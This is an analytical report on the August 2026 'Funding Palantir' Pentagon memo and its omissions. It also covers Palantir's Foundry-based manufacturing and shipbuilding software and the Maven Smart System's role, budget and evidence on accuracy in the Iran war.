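# The Pentagon's August 2026 "Funding Palantir" memo

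## What the memo says and what it leaves out

"Funding Palantir" is the subject line of a one-page memo from Steve Feinberg, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, dated 4 August 2026. Feinberg told two senior Pentagon officials to fund up to $243.9 million of services from Palantir Technologies, an American data-software company, through 31 March 2027. He also told them to look for more money to cover April 2027 to the end of 2028. Reporters who had seen the memo made it public in the second week of August. Much of the coverage emphasized that Feinberg had named a supplier but no product, contract or legal reason for buying without competition.

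The deputy secretary is the Defense Department's second-ranking civilian. Feinberg came to government from the investment firm Cerberus Capital Management, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held his confirmation hearing in February 2025. The memo's letterhead reads "Deputy Secretary of War", as The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* notes. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, but Congress has not changed its legal name.

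Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded and Alex Karp runs, makes software that combines data from many separate systems so that people can search and analyze it. Its customers are government agencies and, increasingly, private companies. Its best-known product for the US military is the Maven Smart System, which displays battlefield data and helps commanders identify targets. On 9 March 2026, Feinberg wrote a separate memo, obtained by DefenseScoop, that made Maven a program of record, meaning a military program with its own continuing line in the defense budget. Maven does not appear in the passages that reporters have quoted from the August memo.

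### The two instructions

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* quotes the memo's instructions. Feinberg addressed them to the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees how the department buys and maintains its weapons, and to the comptroller, who manages its budget. He told them to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services", with 31 March 2027 as the end date. He also told them to "identify funding options", "as needed", for the period from 1 April 2027 to 31 December 2028, together with the Army, Navy and Air Force departments.

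The first instruction is much firmer than the second. It has a plain verb, a date and an amount, though "up to" makes that amount only a maximum. The second gives no amount, and "as needed" allows for it to be zero. It also covers 21 months, compared with just under eight for the first, so the memo sets no amount for most of the period Feinberg had in view.

Both are instructions from a senior official to find or set aside money for a purpose, but neither is a contract. The government normally makes a legal commitment to spend, which budget officials call an obligation, when a contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign for the government, signs a contract or an order.

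Feinberg gave his reason in two sentences. He wrote that Palantir "is providing valuable support to improve efficiencies with the defense industrial base", the companies, shipyards, depots and suppliers that make and repair military equipment. He credited the company with helping the department and its prime contractors, the firms that hold the main contracts for a weapon, to understand delays in producing and maintaining "critical munitions and delivery vehicles", and said this was already leading to better processes. Feinberg did not define "delivery vehicles", but he probably meant it in the usual military sense of missiles or aircraft that carry weapons to their targets. The quoted passage gives no example of a delay that the software helped find or shorten.

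The present tense in those sentences implies that Palantir was already doing this work in August. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, describes the order as one to "sustain" funding for the company's work, while DefenseScoop writes of "fresh funding". The published lines fit either description. If Jamison's word is right, the memo may have been a routine step to keep an existing arrangement from running out of money. If the money was for new work, Feinberg was enlarging Palantir's role.

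### What Feinberg left out

In an ordinary government purchase, an office first writes a requirement, which states what it needs a product to do, and then does market research to learn what suppliers already sell. It issues a solicitation, a formal invitation to companies to make offers. It then compares the offers, awards a contract, and pays as the supplier delivers. Feinberg's memo starts near the end of this sequence, with a supplier and a sum of money. Somebody may have done the earlier steps before 4 August, but the quoted text doesn't mention them.

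The memo's most basic omission is which Palantir product it means. "Palantir services" could cover software subscriptions, the company's engineers working alongside military staff, or both. DefenseScoop lists several lines of Palantir's Pentagon business besides Maven, including Warp Speed, which is software for manufacturers, and ShipOS, a platform for shipbuilding. The stated reason, late munitions, does not settle which product Feinberg meant. It seems to point towards the manufacturing software, but Jamison describes Maven, too, as a tool for finding bottlenecks in supply chains and logistics. When DefenseScoop asked, a department official declined to say what the money would buy.

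Nick Wakeman of the trade publication Washington Technology, whose article also ran as Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, found that the memo mentions no specific contract or contract vehicle, which is an existing agreement under which agencies can place orders without writing a new contract. One possible vehicle is the enterprise agreement with Palantir that the U.S. Army (2025) announced on 31 July 2025. It merged 75 contracts into one and allows up to $10 billion of purchases over ten years. (Wakeman's article calls this "a July award", which readers could easily mistake for July 2026.) It is unknown whether officials planned to place the memo's orders through that agreement.

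In September 2026, the Army gave Palantir a contract to improve the Army's ammunition management, according to *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026). The contract is close to the memo's subject and falls within its dates. It might be part of the $243.9 million, or it might have been in preparation long before Feinberg wrote the memo. An outsider cannot tell which, because the memo names no contract or program.

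Feinberg also did not say which of the department's accounts the money should come from. Congress funds defense through separate accounts for separate purposes, and the federal budget year ends on 30 September, so even the first instruction spans two budget years. These complications may be why he wrote to the comptroller. The ceiling is given to the nearest hundred thousand dollars, so it looks like the total of a list or a quote from the company, but neither DefenseScoop nor Wakeman reports where the figure came from.

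Finally, Feinberg cited no legal ground for a sole-source contract, one that an agency awards without competition, and this omission gave the story its headlines. Federal law permits such contracts only on certain grounds, which a contracting officer must set out in a written justification. The omission by itself breaks no rule, because the justification is required for the contract, not for the memo. The lines that DefenseScoop quotes do not forbid competition either. Still, it is difficult to see how officials could hold an open competition for money that their superior has already marked for one company.

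### Who saw the memo

Federal News Network, which covers the federal workforce and contracting, obtained a copy of the memo. Washington Technology and DefenseScoop each viewed a copy, and The Register, a technology news site, cited a source. All four reports agree on the amount, the memo's date and the March 2027 deadline, but they disagree on two smaller matters.

| Report | Access to the memo | Status | End of the second period |
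|---|---|---|---|
| DefenseScoop | Viewed it on 12 August | Issued on 4 August | 31 December 2028 |
| Washington Technology, in Defense One | Viewed it | Not stated | 28 December 2028 |
| Federal News Network, as relayed by Jamison | Obtained it | Draft | December 2028 |
| The Register, as relayed by The Next Web | Cited a source | Draft | End of 2028 |

DefenseScoop gives the end date as 31 December in a direct quotation, while Washington Technology gives 28 December in a paraphrase. The 28 is probably a slip, and the writer may have carried it over from the year, 2028. The three-day difference wouldn't matter over a 21-month period.

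A more serious question is whether Feinberg ever issued the memo. If it was only a draft, he or his staff could still have changed or dropped it, and officials had no duty to act on it. The Register's source could not say whether the deal was final. The official who answered DefenseScoop called the document a "planning directive" and "standard practice". Those would be odd terms for an unissued draft, so it is more likely than not that the memo, or something very like it, went out. Some reporters may have seen a copy from before Feinberg approved it, in which case both descriptions are correct. But neither DefenseScoop nor Washington Technology mentions a signature, so the question remains open.

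### "Find uses" and "funding options"

The subheading of Defense One's version says the memo "orders agencies to find uses for the company's software". That wording does not appear in any quoted part of the memo. The closest phrase in the text is "identify funding options", which is a different task from finding uses for the software.

An official told to identify funding options takes the purpose of the software as given and searches the budget for money to pay for it. The purpose may be good or bad, and someone may or may not have written it down properly, but she is not being told to invent it. An official told to find uses for the software would have to go around the department asking who could do something with Palantir, and any need she then wrote down would exist because of the purchase. To say that Feinberg ordered this would be a serious charge, since it would mean he had decided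 to spend the money before anyone knew what it was for.

Wakeman's article is closer to the quoted text than the line above it. He writes that Feinberg directed officials to identify options for more spending on Palantir products. Other descriptions are stronger than the memo's wording. Federal News Network writes in its summary line that the memo calls for "additional funding through 2028", omitting "options" and "as needed". Wakeman opens by describing a "pledge to pay" the company up to $243.9 million, but the memo is an internal order to two officials that promises Palantir nothing and that the company could not enforce.

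Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, offered The Register a milder interpretation. According to The Next Web, he thought one might read the memo as a deputy secretary asking his subordinates for ideas. That reading fits the second instruction quite well but not the first, because "fund up to $243.9M" is not a request for ideas. Even on the mildest reading of both instructions, Feinberg had settled who would receive the money and left officials to decide how much to spend and where to find it.

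### How large the sum is

On 3 August, the day before the date on Feinberg's memo, Palantir reported revenue of $1.935 billion for the quarter that ended on 30 June, up 93% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. Its net income was about $1.1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Axios (2026) puts sales to the US government at $809 million, up 90%, and sales to American companies at $764 million, up roughly 150%. By these figures, sales to American companies were growing faster than sales to the government, although The Next Web calls the government segment the fastest-growing part of the business.

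If officials spent the full $243.9 million evenly over the 239 days from 4 August 2026 to 31 March 2027, Palantir would receive about $1.02 million a day. That is roughly 11.5% of the approximately $8.9 million a day it took in from the US government in the second quarter. The daily figure is a calculation, not a reported spending plan. Actual payments would depend on the orders contracting officers signed, and the total could fall well short of the ceiling.

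The $809 million includes revenue from civilian customers such as the Agriculture Department, so the sum would be a larger percentage of Palantir's military revenue alone. If the memo continued work that Palantir was already doing, some of the money would replace existing revenue, and the company's sales would rise by less than the ceiling suggests.

A million dollars a day is a modest share of Palantir's total revenue, about 4% at the third-quarter pace, and that share has been shrinking. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $2.31 billion, and *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) put the growth over a year at 96%. In August, the company had forecast no more than $2.164 billion for the quarter.

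At the same daily rate, the 21 months after March 2027 would cost about $654 million, bringing the total to nearly $900 million. But Feinberg set no rate for that period, and officials might find that they need no money for it, or much more than that estimate.

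## Palantir's software for weapons production and military supply

The delays that Feinberg mentioned in the memo had become urgent by the summer of 2026. In the first month of its war with Iran, the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Patriot and THAAD missile-defense interceptors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon presses defense firms to build weapons as Iran war depletes stocks*. The newspaper also reported an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the global stock of Patriot missiles had fallen from 2,200 before the war to fewer than 827 by August, and the THAAD stock from 452 to fewer than 278. That month, Feinberg gave defense companies 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries.

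Feinberg also chairs the Munitions Acceleration Council, which the Pentagon set up in 2025. The council has looked at doubling or quadrupling production of about a dozen munitions, according to Defense Daily's *No Estimate From Military Officials On Future Percentage Of Low-Cost Munitions*. Its list has since grown to 14 weapons, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 ‘critical’ weapons for 2027* takes from budget documents. Grouped by main purpose, they are:

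| Purpose | Weapons |
|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles and aircraft | Patriot PAC-3 MSE, THAAD, SM-3 Block IB, SM-3 Block IIA, SM-6 |
| Striking ships and land targets | Tomahawk and its Maritime Strike version, Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, Precision Strike Missile, extended-range Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, Low-Cost Hypersonic Strike Weapon, Low-Cost Cruise Missile |
| Air-to-air combat | Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile, Joint Advanced Tactical Missile |

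These weapons take years to make, even with more money. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* puts the manufacturing lead time for systems such as THAAD and Tomahawk at 25 to 51 months. The Pentagon asked for 857 THAAD interceptors in its 2027 budget, up from 37 the year before. Interceptors ordered in October 2026, when that budget year began, would arrive between November 2028 and January 2031. The second period in Feinberg's memo ends in December 2028, so Palantir's software would have to speed up mostly weapons that were already on order to make a difference within the memo's dates.

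### How Foundry combines separate records

Palantir's products for factories and shipyards run on Foundry, its general-purpose data platform. Large manufacturing programs often have no single place where anyone can see the whole schedule, and Foundry addresses that problem. A missile's prime contractor keeps its orders and stock in an enterprise resource planning system, the software a company uses to run purchasing, inventory and accounts. Each supplier has its own system. The government office in charge of the missile may track contract deadlines in another system or a spreadsheet, and the same rocket motor may have a different part number in each.

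The first step is to connect these sources to Foundry. Palantir's *The Ontology system* lists planning systems, industrial databases, sensors and document stores among the sources that customers can connect. This puts the records in one place but does not yet integrate them.

Engineers then map the records onto what Palantir calls an ontology, a model of the things an organization deals with and the relations between them. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the main elements of an ontology as objects, properties and links. In a missile program, each motor could be an object, with its supplier's promised delivery date as a property. Links would connect the motor to the missile that needs it, and the missile to a slot on the assembly line. Most of the hard work is in this step, because someone has to establish, for example, that part 4471 in one system is the same motor as part RM-20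 in another.

Once the links exist, the software can compare dates across companies and flag conflicts, such as a motor expected to arrive after assembly is due to start. This comparison is simple arithmetic and needs no AI, though customers can add AI tools to summarize documents or suggest what to do.

Finally, users can act on what they see. Palantir's *Object edits and materializations* defines an action as a single transaction that changes the properties of one or more objects. With one action, a planner could postpone an assembly slot and free its parts for another missile. An action can also have side effects outside the model, according to Palantir's *Core concepts*, and a customer might use one to notify the supplier. Administrators assign roles that limit what each user may see and change. Palantir regards the ability to take actions as the main difference between Foundry and software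 that only analyzes data, though rival products do many of the same things.

A combined model contains the errors in its sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested a random sample of 94 of the Army's 1,371 records of ammunition at three contractor-owned sites. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* reports that some of the ammunition had the wrong location in the Army's Logistics Modernization Program, a large supply and accounting system. Palantir now has an order to modernize that system's user interface, according to a listing on the contract database HigherGov. A better interface might help staff notice a wrong location, but they would still have to physically find the ammunition.

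### A worked example

The missile in this example is fictional, and so are all its numbers. It has three components: a rocket motor, a seeker that guides it to the target, and a control section that moves its fins. The prime contractor orders all three on day 0. The motor takes 300 days to arrive, the seeker 360 and the control section 240. Final assembly and testing take another 60 days and cannot begin until every component is there. The planned delivery date is therefore:

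max(300, 360, 240) + 60 = day 420

On day 150, the motor supplier discovers a fault in its production line and expects to deliver 100 days late, on day 400. The new delivery date is:

max(400, 360, 240) + 60 = day 460

The missile is 40 days late, not 100, because the motor originally had 60 days to spare before the seeker arrived. The contractor could try several fixes:

| Fix | Last component to arrive | Delivery | Delay |
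|---|---|---|---|
| None | Motor, day 400 | Day 460 | 40 days |
| Speed up the seeker by 50 days | Motor, day 400 | Day 460 | 40 days |
| Speed up the motor by 30 days | Motor, day 370 | Day 430 | 10 days |
| Speed up the motor by 60 days | Seeker, day 360 | Day 420 | None |
| Shorten assembly by 20 days | Motor, day 400 | Day 440 | 20 days |

Speeding up the seeker doesn't help, though a manager with only the original plan might well choose it because the seeker had the longest lead time. Speeding up the motor helps only for the first 40 days saved. After that, the seeker is the last component again, so the contractor gains nothing by paying for a faster motor.

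In Foundry, the supplier's new date would change one property in the motor's record. The software could follow the links from the motor to the missile and its assembly slot, calculate day 460 and alert a planner. The planner could then compare the fixes before paying for one.

The timing of the alert can matter even more. Suppose a second supplier could make the motor in 220 days. If the contractor learns of the fault on day 150 and orders at once, the replacement arrives on day 370 and the missile is only 10 days late. If it learns on day 300, when the motor fails to arrive, the replacement would arrive on day 520, so waiting for the original supplier is quicker. With a second supplier available, the early warning saves 30 days.

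Often no such solution is available. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Army ordered a General Dynamics subsidiary to stop work on an artillery-shell project in August 2025 and kept the order in force until April 2026. Part of the problem was equipment that did not meet the contract's technical requirements. Software might have shown this delay, but the Army already knew about it.

Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike hypersonic missiles a year, against a target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). GAO had earlier found "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards" in the missile's production. Engineers must write good instructions before software can help by giving every worker the current version.

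### Who uses the software

Army Vantage is an Army-wide data platform that runs on Foundry. Commanders and their staffs use it to combine records on soldiers, equipment and readiness, so it is used for much more than weapons production. Terrill lists it among several programs in which Palantir has helped bring AI into the military's daily work and decisions.

Much less is public about ENDOR. American Oversight, a watchdog group that requests government records, published Defense Department contract documents about it in May 2026. The group's *DOD for Records Related to Palantir Contracts and ENDOR* (2026) describes ENDOR in one line as a specific "interaction" (probably a slip for "iteration") of Foundry that manages logistics. This description fits the supply side of the work Feinberg praised but does not connect ENDOR to munitions or to the memo.

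Warp Speed, which DefenseScoop calls a "manufacturing operating system", helps run factories. Some defense companies have also made agreements with Palantir for their own plants. Mercury Systems, which makes processing electronics for military programs, announced one in August 2026. The agreement begins with two workflows for planning materials, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Mercury, Palantir Partner to Drive Factory Automation for DOW Programs* (2026), and Palantir will also help build an ontology of Mercury's operations. Boeing's defense division and GE Aerospace have agreements with Palantir too. These companies are closer to the "prime contractor understanding" in Feinberg's memo than Vantage is.

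ShipOS, the Navy's version for shipbuilding, is the best documented of these systems. It began as trials called "Warp Speed for Warships" at two private shipyards, General Dynamics Electric Boat and HII Newport News. An organization called BlueForge Alliance paid for the trials, according to The Maritime Executive. In December 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan announced a $448 million investment to extend the software to more shipyards and suppliers, starting with those that build and repair nuclear submarines. Seawaves describes the sum as "up to $448 million in authorized funding", so it is a ceiling, like the $243.9 million in Feinberg's memo. One shipbuilding supplier, Keel, is connecting its business system to Palantir's platforms.

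ShipOS is supposed to show Navy managers which submarines are under construction, whether each is on schedule, and when its parts will arrive. In DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025), Matthew Babin, who runs Palantir's shipbuilding work, compared this to the view of military operations that Maven gives commanders, calling ShipOS the same thing "but for force construction".

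The initial contract lasts two years and aims to reach 100 suppliers. Its payment terms are unusual. Officials told reporters that Palantir's pay would depend heavily on results, for example cutting the delivery time for a particular valve from 12 months to 10, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). After the two years, the Navy and Palantir hope that the shipbuilders and suppliers will pay for the software with their own money. If many of them do, that will be fairly good evidence that it is useful.

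The quoted text of Feinberg's memo contains no such condition, though the contracts that follow from it could include one. The memo's ceiling also allows faster spending, at $1.02 million a day compared with about $0.61 million a day for $448 million spread evenly over two years. Some of the memo's money might be for ShipOS.

### Evidence of "process improvements"

Feinberg credited Palantir with "process improvements" based on a better understanding of delays, but he gave no figures for either. He also did not claim that any munition had arrived sooner, the result that would matter most in a shortage.

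The closest published figures come from the shipyard trials, which involve submarines rather than munitions. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) gives results from two yards, Electric Boat and the Navy-owned Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who leads Palantir's defense business, gave another result in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher* (2025).

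| Task | Before | With the software | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine schedule planning at Electric Boat | 160 hours of manual work | Under 10 minutes | Navy |
| Reviewing materials at Portsmouth | Weeks | Under one hour | Navy |
| Processing a supplier's list of parts and materials | 200 hours | 12 seconds | Palantir |

The figures for these very large savings come from the buyer and the seller, not from a study. The Navy's announcement leaves out how many schedules the planners compared, how long the trial lasted, and whether the ten minutes include checking the result. It also gives no result for Newport News, where one of the trials took place.

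Even the baseline is unclear. The Navy wrote only of "160 manual hours". The interview summary describes what appears to be the same case, but gives the figure as 160 hours a week across four full-time employees at one shipyard. If that is right, the software saves the equivalent of four jobs at a yard with thousands of workers. However, The Maritime Executive cites the Navy as saying that the software saved a total of "hundreds of hours" on scheduling and material reviews together. At 160 hours a week, schedule planning alone would save more than 300 hours in two weeks, so either the trial was very short or the 160 hours was not a weekly figure.

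The bigger problem is that all three figures measure office work. In the example above, a planner who could redo the schedule in ten minutes would still have to wait until day 400 for the motor. Faster planning may help indirectly, because a yard that can redo its schedule every morning can move workers away from jobs that lack parts, which would probably prevent some idle time. But planning hours don't measure the effect on delivery dates.

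A Navy spokesperson quoted in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) came closer to Feinberg's claim, saying that the algorithms "forecast bottlenecks weeks in advance". To judge this, one would need to know how many of the forecasts came true and how many bottlenecks the software missed. A few weeks' notice is enough to rearrange work inside a shipyard, but usually too little to find another supplier for a part that takes many months to make.

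Auditors' findings on the Navy's wider spending on submarine suppliers are discouraging. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026) presents GAO's review of the Defense Department's 15 most expensive investments in submarine builders and their suppliers. For each investment, GAO asked for a measurement of performance beforehand, a statement of the expected result, and a record of progress towards it. The department could produce all three for only a few investments, and only three files contained any monthly updates. Because GAO reviewed only the most expensive investments, its findings may not hold for the rest.

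Oakley's findings show that the department has often spent money on this industry without recording whether it helped. By June 2025, after years of such investments, shipbuilders were completing about one Virginia-class submarine a year, half the Navy's goal. The findings don't assess ShipOS, which was probably too recent to be among the 15 because the Navy announced it late in GAO's review.

GAO's review also supports the case for such software. The Navy took several months to give the auditors a list of its investments, partly because it kept the data in different systems, which is the kind of problem Foundry is meant to solve. In February 2026, Navy officials told GAO that they planned a central dashboard covering more than 1,300 projects.

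The department's munitions records are no better. In November 2026, GAO's *DOD Munitions* found that the department has no overall plan linking production and funding to the number of weapons it needs, and no measures of progress towards such a plan. The department has a data tool for tracking munitions, which GAO does not identify as Palantir's, but officials have not regularly checked its figures against those of the military services. The Army's new ammunition software from Palantir can't yet improve these records, because the company has a year from September 2026 to develop it.

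If missile deliveries rise in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to Palantir, because the Pentagon is changing many other things at the same time. In August 2026 it awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple PAC-3 production by 2030, and it plans to penalize manufacturers that miss their production targets. Either measure could raise output without better software.

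ShipOS offers a better chance of a fair test. A contract that rewards Palantir when a valve is delivered in 10 months instead of 12 requires a record of the earlier delivery time, so the Navy should have at least some baselines. If the software reaches the 100 suppliers in stages, the Navy could also compare delivery times between suppliers that have it and those still waiting.

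## The Maven Smart System and its place in the budget

On 9 March 2026, five months before the memo, Feinberg wrote to the Pentagon's leaders about another Palantir purchase. Unlike the memo, this letter named the product, the Maven Smart System, which US forces were then using to find and strike targets in Iran. Feinberg wanted to make Maven a lasting program, so he gave it a responsible office, a contract vehicle and a path into the long-term budget.

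### From drone video to targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label objects in drone video with AI. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the project's main industry partner since.

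Unwatched video was only part of the problem, because other useful data sat in many separate systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said in March 2026 that people had once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Those figures are his recollection, but they explain why a project about video became one about combining data.

"Maven" on its own usually means the wider government program, which includes the computer-vision models that recognize objects. The Maven Smart System is the software people use to view those models' results and act on them. In 2022, the Biden administration split the work between two organizations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the Defense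 Department, paid for the Palantir licenses and managed the functions that work with text.

### What an operator sees

The system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports, along with records of troops and supplies. CSIS, citing journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system combines these sources, which is much the same task that Foundry performs for factories.

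Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores, and draw a yellow box around each one. Language models can answer questions about documents users upload, look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help develop possible courses of action.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. With a few clicks, he turned an object on the screen into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow. The software can then compare the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Stanley said people used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

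A human can intervene in this process when an analyst confirms or rejects the label, when someone chooses the target and the weapon, and when someone orders the strike. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for approving targets, according to Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*.

How much protection this gives depends on how carefully people check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the models flag 1,000 objects, 50 of them with wrong labels, and a human must approve every target. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will let five through. If they are tired or have learned to trust the yellow boxes, they might catch only 60% and let 20 through.

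The language models have also become a procurement problem. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it powered these functions in Maven. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. DefenseScoop later reported that the department was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. CSIS was unsure which other company's models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. Whatever testers learned about Maven's accuracy with Claude may not hold for a replacement model.

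### Contracts and budget requests

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract | Up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| Spring 2026 | Request to widen access in fiscal 2027 | More than $1.5 billion |

The 2024 contract moved the system from prototype to regular use. According to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*, the first order was worth $153 million and added licenses to a base of hundreds. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the system would reach thousands of users at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function such as transport. Albon names the Army as the buyer, while Defense Daily names the CDAO. Both would be right if the Army signed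 on the CDAO's behalf.

The first two amounts in the table are ceilings on what the department may order over several years. The third is a request to Congress for one year of funding, and it is larger than the ceiling through 2029. To spend it, officials would have to raise that ceiling again or use another contract. The Army's enterprise agreement, which has a $10 billion limit, has enough room for now, but at $1.5 billion a year, Maven alone would use it up in under seven years.

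The request sits within a larger budget program called Mission Command Applications, which also pays for engineers, cloud computing and software from other companies. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives its size by year:

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
| 2026 | More than $240 million |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion (requested) |
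| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year (planned) |

The department planned to ask for more than $9.6 billion over five years. CSIS gives a slightly different figure for 2027, $2.3 billion, because it counts the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system, together with Maven.

The 2026 amount is close to the $243.9 million in Feinberg's August memo, but this is probably a coincidence. Fiscal 2026 had less than two months left when he wrote the memo, and the memo's first spending period ran six months past the end of that fiscal year.

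### Use in Iran and evidence on accuracy

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in March that every combatant command already used it. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps made accounts available on 1 October to authorized personnel at every level of the covered units.

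Much of the growth came with the war. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This differs from the time spent on each decision, since many teams work at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list before the war. But at that pace it matters how many targets someone checked properly, and Harper's account includes no figure from Stanley or Mazol for that or for errors.

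The published evidence for Maven's benefits is mostly about speed and staffing. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, though the comparison is rough. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but neither the staffing comparison nor the official's figures measure rigor or judgment.

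Independent evidence on harm is less favorable, though it comes from an earlier stage of the project. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, and found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced it. In an article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) adds that there is no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. The timing does not prove that AI caused the rise in deaths, since commanders may have ordered more strikes or changed the rules for them. The early tools were also much simpler than the system that US forces used in Iran. Still, anyone who claims that Maven spares civilians should cite better data than this, and so far its advocates have not.

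A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised similar doubts. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outsider's opinion doesn't establish that Maven picked the school.

Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war was still going on in late November. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says analysts must be trained to know when to question a machine's recommendation.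 These are expert judgments about over-reliance. Measuring it would require a record of how often reviewers rejected the system's suggestions and how often they were right to.

### The letter of 9 March

Feinberg's four-page letter went to senior Pentagon officials and military commanders. It gave them almost two dozen tasks, most of them to complete by 30 September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) and Reuters describe the main ones:

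- Make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September.
- Move its oversight from the NGA to the CDAO within 30 days.
- Move all its contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement, with the Army handling later contracting.

Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. The plan was to cover the option of a new office as Maven's permanent home. In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider effort and was not tracking progress towards concrete aims.

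A program of record has its own budget line, the department's formal approval, and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the department's five-year spending plan. Without that status, officials may have to pay for a product out of several budgets or argue for it again each year. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight called the new status "as permanent a position as a program can get" in the department. Congress still votes on the money every year, so the status does not guarantee funding.

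Feinberg argued the change would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. The promise of rigorous testing is a little worrying, because thousands of people were already using Maven in a war by March. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, said the status "wasn't necessary" and thought it was useful mainly as a signal to the military services to organize training and maintenance. In her view, Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and the new rules might slow its improvement.

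The status belongs to the government's program, not to Palantir, so the department could in principle keep Maven and change its supplier, though this may be hard in practice. Stanley has called the system Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", which suggests that the department rents it. A Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, but also as commercial software containing the department's data and interfaces. If the government owns only the data and interfaces, a new supplier would have to rebuild the rest. One former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Palantir could be locked in "for a decade" if Maven became the platform that all the others depended on.

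According to a 2024 Palantir press release, Maven had already become a program of record at the NGA in 2023. That status probably applied to the NGA's wider Maven program, and Feinberg's letter to the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop asked how the two transitions differed, but a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operational security.

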